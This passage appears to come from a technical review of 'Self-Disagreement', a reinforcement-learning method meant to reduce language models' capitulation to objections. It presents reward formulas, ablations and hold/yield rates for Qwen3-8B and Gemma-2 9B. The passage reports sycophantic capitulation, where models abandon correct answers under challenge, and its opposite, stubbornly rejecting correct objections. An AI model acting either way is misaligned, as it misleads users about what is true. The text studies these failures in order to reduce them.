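2. In a separate context, the same model sees the question and that answer, and writes an objection to it, even if the answer looks correct.
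3. Back in its first role, the model reads the objection and gives a verdict on whether the objection's answer is right.
4. The model gives its final answer.

The model never sees the reference answer, so it can't object only to wrong answers. If it faced objections only when it was wrong, it could learn to accept every objection. The training update excludes the objection itself, so the model isn't rewarded for making its objections easier to dismiss.

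Across 256,000 training exchanges, the objection gave the right answer in 38% of the cases where the first answer was wrong. It also gave the right answer in 43% of the cases where the first answer was right, so the two answers often agreed.

The reward, apart from two special cases, is

first answer + final answer + 0.4 × verdict − 0.5 × capitulation − 0.5 × stubbornness,

where each term is 1 if the answer or verdict is right, or if the error occurred, and 0 otherwise. One is the doubled credit mentioned earlier, for a right final answer after the first answer and the objection were both wrong. The other is that the whole exchange earns −0.75 if the program can't read the first answer or the verdict.

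The table shows what each decision earns in a dispute if the final answer follows the verdict.

| Who is right | Right decision | Wrong decision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first answer | Hold: 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4 | Surrender: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Only the objection | Yield: 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | Refuse: −0.5 | 1.9 |

Correctly holding earns more in total than correctly yielding because it includes the point for a right first answer, but that answer is already fixed when the model decides. The decision depends only on how much more holding earns than yielding when the first answer is right, and how much more yielding earns than holding when the objection is right. These two differences are equal, so the model should yield whenever the objection is more likely to be right. Without the penalty for stubbornness, the second difference would be 1.4, and the model would need to be 58%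 sure of the objection before yielding.

### Results under challenge

Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with GRPO on questions from eight collections, covering mathematics, science, code and general reasoning. For Qwen, they kept 476 questions that the untrained model got right more than 5% but no more than 60% of the time. They compared the method with several alternatives trained on the same data, and ran all the comparisons themselves. A program can check the answers by matching them exactly against a reference.

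The table gives Qwen3-8B's results on 327 held-out questions after each version received its own objection. Capitulation is a percentage of all 327 questions, not only those the model first got right.

| Training | Capitulation | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 62.8 |
| Right first answers only, no exchange | 13.9 | 61.7 |
| SCoRe | 12.2 | 64.9 |
| Second pass without an opponent | 15.0 | 60.7 |
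| Full exchange, only the first answer rewarded | 14.0 | 61.8 |
| Full exchange, verdict required but not rewarded | 2.9 | 70.5 |
| Self-Disagreement | 1.0 | 73.5 |

Capitulation fell only in the two versions rewarded for their answer after an objection. Including objections in training wasn't enough, as the version trained on the full exchange but not rewarded for its final answer capitulated about as often as the version trained without objections. Differences of a few points among the first five rows mean little, because the untrained model's figure varied by about 2.3 points between repeated tests.

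The result for the second pass without an opponent is surprising, because that training penalised the model for abandoning right answers. Abbasloo and Cheng attribute this to the lack of disagreement in the training. The model practised changing or keeping its answer, but never had to decide whether an argument against it was sound. The penalty may also have had little to correct, since in another of their tests untrained Qwen3-8B kept its answer 95% of the time when simply asked to review it.

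The comparison also favours the models that had practised the task. Every model had to read an objection, give a verdict on it and then answer, but only the versions trained on the full exchange with a verdict had done this before. Leaving out the request for a verdict didn't help the others, and on Qwen their capitulation rose by about 7 points. But they still had to respond to an objection, which their training had never included.

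Abbasloo and Cheng had to implement SCoRe themselves. They kept its request to reconsider, its two stages, and the penalties and bonus from the original mathematics experiments. They trained Qwen3-8B for 125 steps in each stage and Gemma-2 9B for 50. The algorithm compared each sample with the seven others for the same question. Their results therefore show how well skill at unprompted review carries over to an argued challenge, which SCoRe was not designed to train models for.

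They also tested the models on nine public benchmarks, again with each model answering its own objection. The table gives average final accuracy in per cent and the change from the first answer in percentage points, calculated from their figures.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, final | Change | Gemma-2 9B, final | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | −3.3 | 19.9 | −7.1 |
| Right first answers only | 50.1 | −4.0 | 23.1 | −13.9 |
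| Second pass without an opponent | 50.8 | −3.4 | 28.5 | −8.4 |
| Verdict on its own answer, no opponent | 52.4 | −2.5 | 29.3 | −7.8 |
| SCoRe | 53.2 | −2.1 | 31.5 | −1.4 |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.9 | +0.3 | 37.8 | +0.9 |

The benefit of Self-Disagreement is that an objection no longer lowers accuracy, which fell in every other version. The exchange added less than one point to the accuracy of its first answers, so a user who wanted only the best answer could skip the exchange and lose almost nothing. On Gemma, the method beat SCoRe by 6.3 points, 4.0 of which were already present in the first answers.

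More computing without training did not close the gap either. Taking the majority of 64 final answers brought untrained Qwen3-8B to 52.2%.

The same recipe reduced capitulation on four more open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Capitulation fell from 20.2% to 2.6% on Gemma 3 12B, but only from 1.8% to 0.8% on Qwen3 14B, which had hardly capitulated before training. Abbasloo and Cheng had predicted this small effect. On the original two models, the advantage also lasted through three rounds of objections. Qwen3-8B was right in all three rounds on 70.0% of the questions after Self-Disagreement training, compared with at most 53.9% for any alternative.

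### Which parts of the reward matter

In another experiment, Abbasloo and Cheng changed the reward but kept the exchange the same. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B on the same 327 questions, in per cent, from one training run each.

| Reward | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 69.1 | 60.6 |
| First and final answers | 70.3 | 68.2 |
| Full reward, but no verdict | 68.2 | 59.9 |
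| Verdict rewarded, no stubbornness penalty | 70.6 | 71.9 |
| Full reward | 70.9 | 72.2 |

Final accuracy varied much more than first-answer accuracy, which supports the claim that handling a challenge is a separate skill. The table gives less support for the penalties. Without a verdict, the version with both penalties got 27 fewer questions right than the version that only rewarded right answers. The version with penalties also added the double credit and the penalty for unreadable output, so the comparison can't show which addition lowered the score.

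The version without a stubbornness penalty answered only one fewer question correctly than the version with the full reward. It still had penalties for capitulating and for accepting a wrong objection, and a bonus of 0.3 for corrections the model made by itself. By the earlier argument, it should have leaned towards refusing to yield. The published figures include its accuracy but not its holding and yielding rates, so it may have leaned that way without losing much accuracy.

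Abbasloo and Cheng shifted the balance by changing the stubbornness penalty directly. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 lowers the doubt needed for yielding to 36%. On a fixed set of first answers and objections, from seventeen challengers ranging from small open models to frontier systems, the yielding rate rose from 58.3% to 64.8% and the holding rate fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. The average of the two hardly changed, so the higher penalty made the model more willing to yield but no better at telling when it should.

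Rewarding correct verdicts shifted the balance the other way. Compared with a model that had to give a verdict but earned no reward for it, the full method's holding rate was 6.2 points higher and its yielding rate was 7.6 points lower. The reward reduced capitulation but did not measurably improve the average of the two rates.

The content of the objection mattered too. In one variant, the researchers replaced every objection with the same passage, which criticised the solution's rigour without naming a fault or proposing an answer. Training with this passage gained 2.7 points over the untrained model on the nine benchmarks, compared with 5.9 for the full method. Because the passage could never be right, the variant trained the model only to hold its answer, so about half of the benefit may come from learning not to give way just because it is criticised. Training with objections from Qwen3-14B,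 a larger model, gained 5.1 points, no more than training with the model's own.

### Better judgement or greater reluctance

A model that has only become less likely to change its answers will also capitulate less. The table shows how the models responded to the seventeen challengers when each model started from its own first answers. Rates are in per cent, and the averages are calculated from them.

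| Model and training | Holds | Yields | Average | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 53.3 | 84.1 | 68.7 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 49.1 | 86.1 | 67.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 88.9 | 53.3 | 71.1 | 9.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B, none | 25.1 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 28.9 | 90.2 | 59.6 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 89.5 | 55.4 | 72.5 | 10.6 |

Untrained Gemma accepted most challenges, right or wrong. Untrained Qwen accepted most correct challenges, but also abandoned its right answer in nearly half of the disputes where the challenger was wrong. After training, Qwen3-8B kept far more of its right answers but accepted only about half of the correct challenges, down from 84.1%.

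Its accuracy still rose because the challengers were usually wrong. The trained model alone was right in 41.2% of the exchanges, and the challenger alone in 13.0%. The higher holding rate therefore added 14.7 points to accuracy, and the lower yielding rate subtracted 4.0. If both rates stayed the same, training would lower accuracy once the challenger was right in more than about 54% of the exchanges where only one side was right.

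Something similar happened when Gemma-2 9B faced the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemma's score fell from 76.3% before training to 72.3% after. Gemma would have scored higher by accepting every answer GPT-5.6 Sol proposed.

Abbasloo and Cheng use the odds ratio to separate judgement from reluctance. It divides the odds that the model holds when it is right by the odds that it holds when it is wrong. For untrained Qwen3-8B, the calculation is

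(53.3 / 46.7) / (15.9 / 84.1) ≈ 6.0.

A model that held or yielded regardless of who was right would have a ratio of 1, however often it yielded. Training raised the ratio to 9.1, so by this measure it made the model better at choosing when to hold and when to yield.

But the improvement explains only a small part of the accuracy gain on Qwen. If the model had become just as reluctant while its odds ratio stayed at 6.0, it would have yielded to 43% of right challenges instead of 53%. Its changed handling of these disputes would still have added about 9.3 points, rather than 10.7. This assumes a model can become more reluctant without its odds ratio changing, which may not be true.

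#### Giving every model the same dispute

Abbasloo and Cheng gave every model the same first answers and objections, so that only the final answers could differ. The first answers came from the untrained model on the nine benchmarks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote an objection to each. All figures are percentages.

| Model and challenger | Untrained: holds, yields | Self-Disagreement: holds, yields | Final accuracy, untrained | Final accuracy, Self-Disagreement |
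|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini | 30.6, 97.0 | 78.0, 73.4 | 52.3 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude | 23.8, 90.6 | 62.6, 70.4 | 49.4 | 55.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B, Gemini | 7.2, 98.5 | 63.1, 75.2 | 52.9 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2 9B, Claude | 6.7, 94.8 | 44.8, 80.3 | 43.2 | 49.5 |

The average of the two rates rose by 9 to 16 points. SCoRe's final accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the untrained model's in all four comparisons. Its apparent advantage on the benchmarks had come largely from better first answers and from responding to its own objections.

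The odds ratio doesn't always match the averages. Calculated from the rates in the table, it falls from about 14 to about 10 after training for Qwen3-8B against Gemini. Odds become very large when a rate is close to 100%, so the untrained model's 97% yielding rate dominates its ratio. The rates are also averages over nine benchmarks, so the calculation is rough.

A more direct test is to make the untrained model switch answers as rarely as the trained one and see whether it scores as well. Abbasloo and Cheng did this by artificially raising the probability that the untrained model's final answer repeated its first. On Gemma, the trained model still averaged 10.4 points higher against Gemini and 7.0 higher against Claude, compared with 16.3 and 11.7 without the adjustment. By this measure, about 60% of the improvement on Gemma came from better judgement and the rest from switching less often.

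The result for Qwen is harder to interpret. The researchers needed much stronger adjustments than they had planned, and against Gemini the adjusted model's average was about 6 points lower than with no adjustment. The adjustment may have damaged the model's judgement rather than only making it more cautious, in which case the remaining gap of 17.7 points overstates how much the model learned from training.

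Instructing the model to hold its answer was not enough to make it do so reliably. Against the fixed objections from the seventeen challengers, untrained Qwen3-8B held its first answer in 53.4% of cases. Telling it to keep that answer unless the opposition proved it wrong beyond doubt raised the rate only to 59.5%.

#### Judging by plausibility

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues studied what makes their trained model switch answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities that the model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative were enough to predict with 96% accuracy whether it would switch. How confident each speaker sounded made no significant difference; in effect, the model compared the two answers and chose the more plausible one.

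That works well for trivia, where a model may recognise a name that it failed to recall. It probably helps less with a multi-step problem, where two numbers can look equally plausible until someone checks the working. Abbasloo and Cheng tested the released Llama 3.1 8B model on their own questions, giving every version the same first answers and objections. Its rate of holding was 15.1 points higher than the original Llama's, but its rate of yielding was 14.7 points lower, so the average of the two rose only from 53.9% to 54.1%. A Llama trained with Self-Disagreement averaged 59.8%. However, the two trained models were trained on different data, and the questions were closer to what Self-Disagreement trains on, so the result doesn't show which method is better.

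### Rewards that make a blanket policy worthless

Scoring both errors doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to tell them apart. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested several ways of reducing sycophancy, both during training and in use. Models that yielded less to unsupported pressure often also updated less on real evidence, even when the training targeted both behaviours. The two behaviours relied on overlapping parts of the network, though the amount of overlap varied between models and tasks. Lee cites a similar finding, that an internal signal for sycophancy also affects how readily a model agrees with users who are right.

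One way to discourage a model from always holding or always yielding is to weight the two kinds of case so that neither policy earns any net reward. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) uses such a reward for a model playing a student with a particular misconception, who should reach the right answer only after feedback that addresses it. After such feedback, the model earns 1 for changing to the right answer and −1 otherwise. After either of two other kinds of feedback, it earns −0.5 for changing to the right answer and 0.5 otherwise.

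If the three kinds of feedback are equally common, the average rewards are:

- always changing: (1 − 0.5 − 0.5) / 3 = 0
- never changing: (−1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0
- changing only after the right feedback: (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.67

Self-Disagreement weights wrongly holding and wrongly yielding equally, regardless of how often the model has the chance to make each error. Untrained Qwen3-8B was right and the challenger wrong in 39.9% of its exchanges with the seventeen challengers, and the reverse was true in 16.4%. With that mix, always holding would earn more reward than always yielding. To remove this advantage, wrongly holding would have to lose the model 2.4 times as much reward as wrongly yielding. With the stubbornness penalty raised to 2, it loses about 1.8 times as much.

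Such a correction would make the two rates more even, but it could lower accuracy. If challengers in actual use are usually wrong, a model with imperfect judgement should lean towards keeping its answer, and equal weights maximise the number of right answers. A developer who expects users to be right more often than the challengers in training needs a different mix of disputes in the training data, or a larger penalty for keeping a wrong answer.
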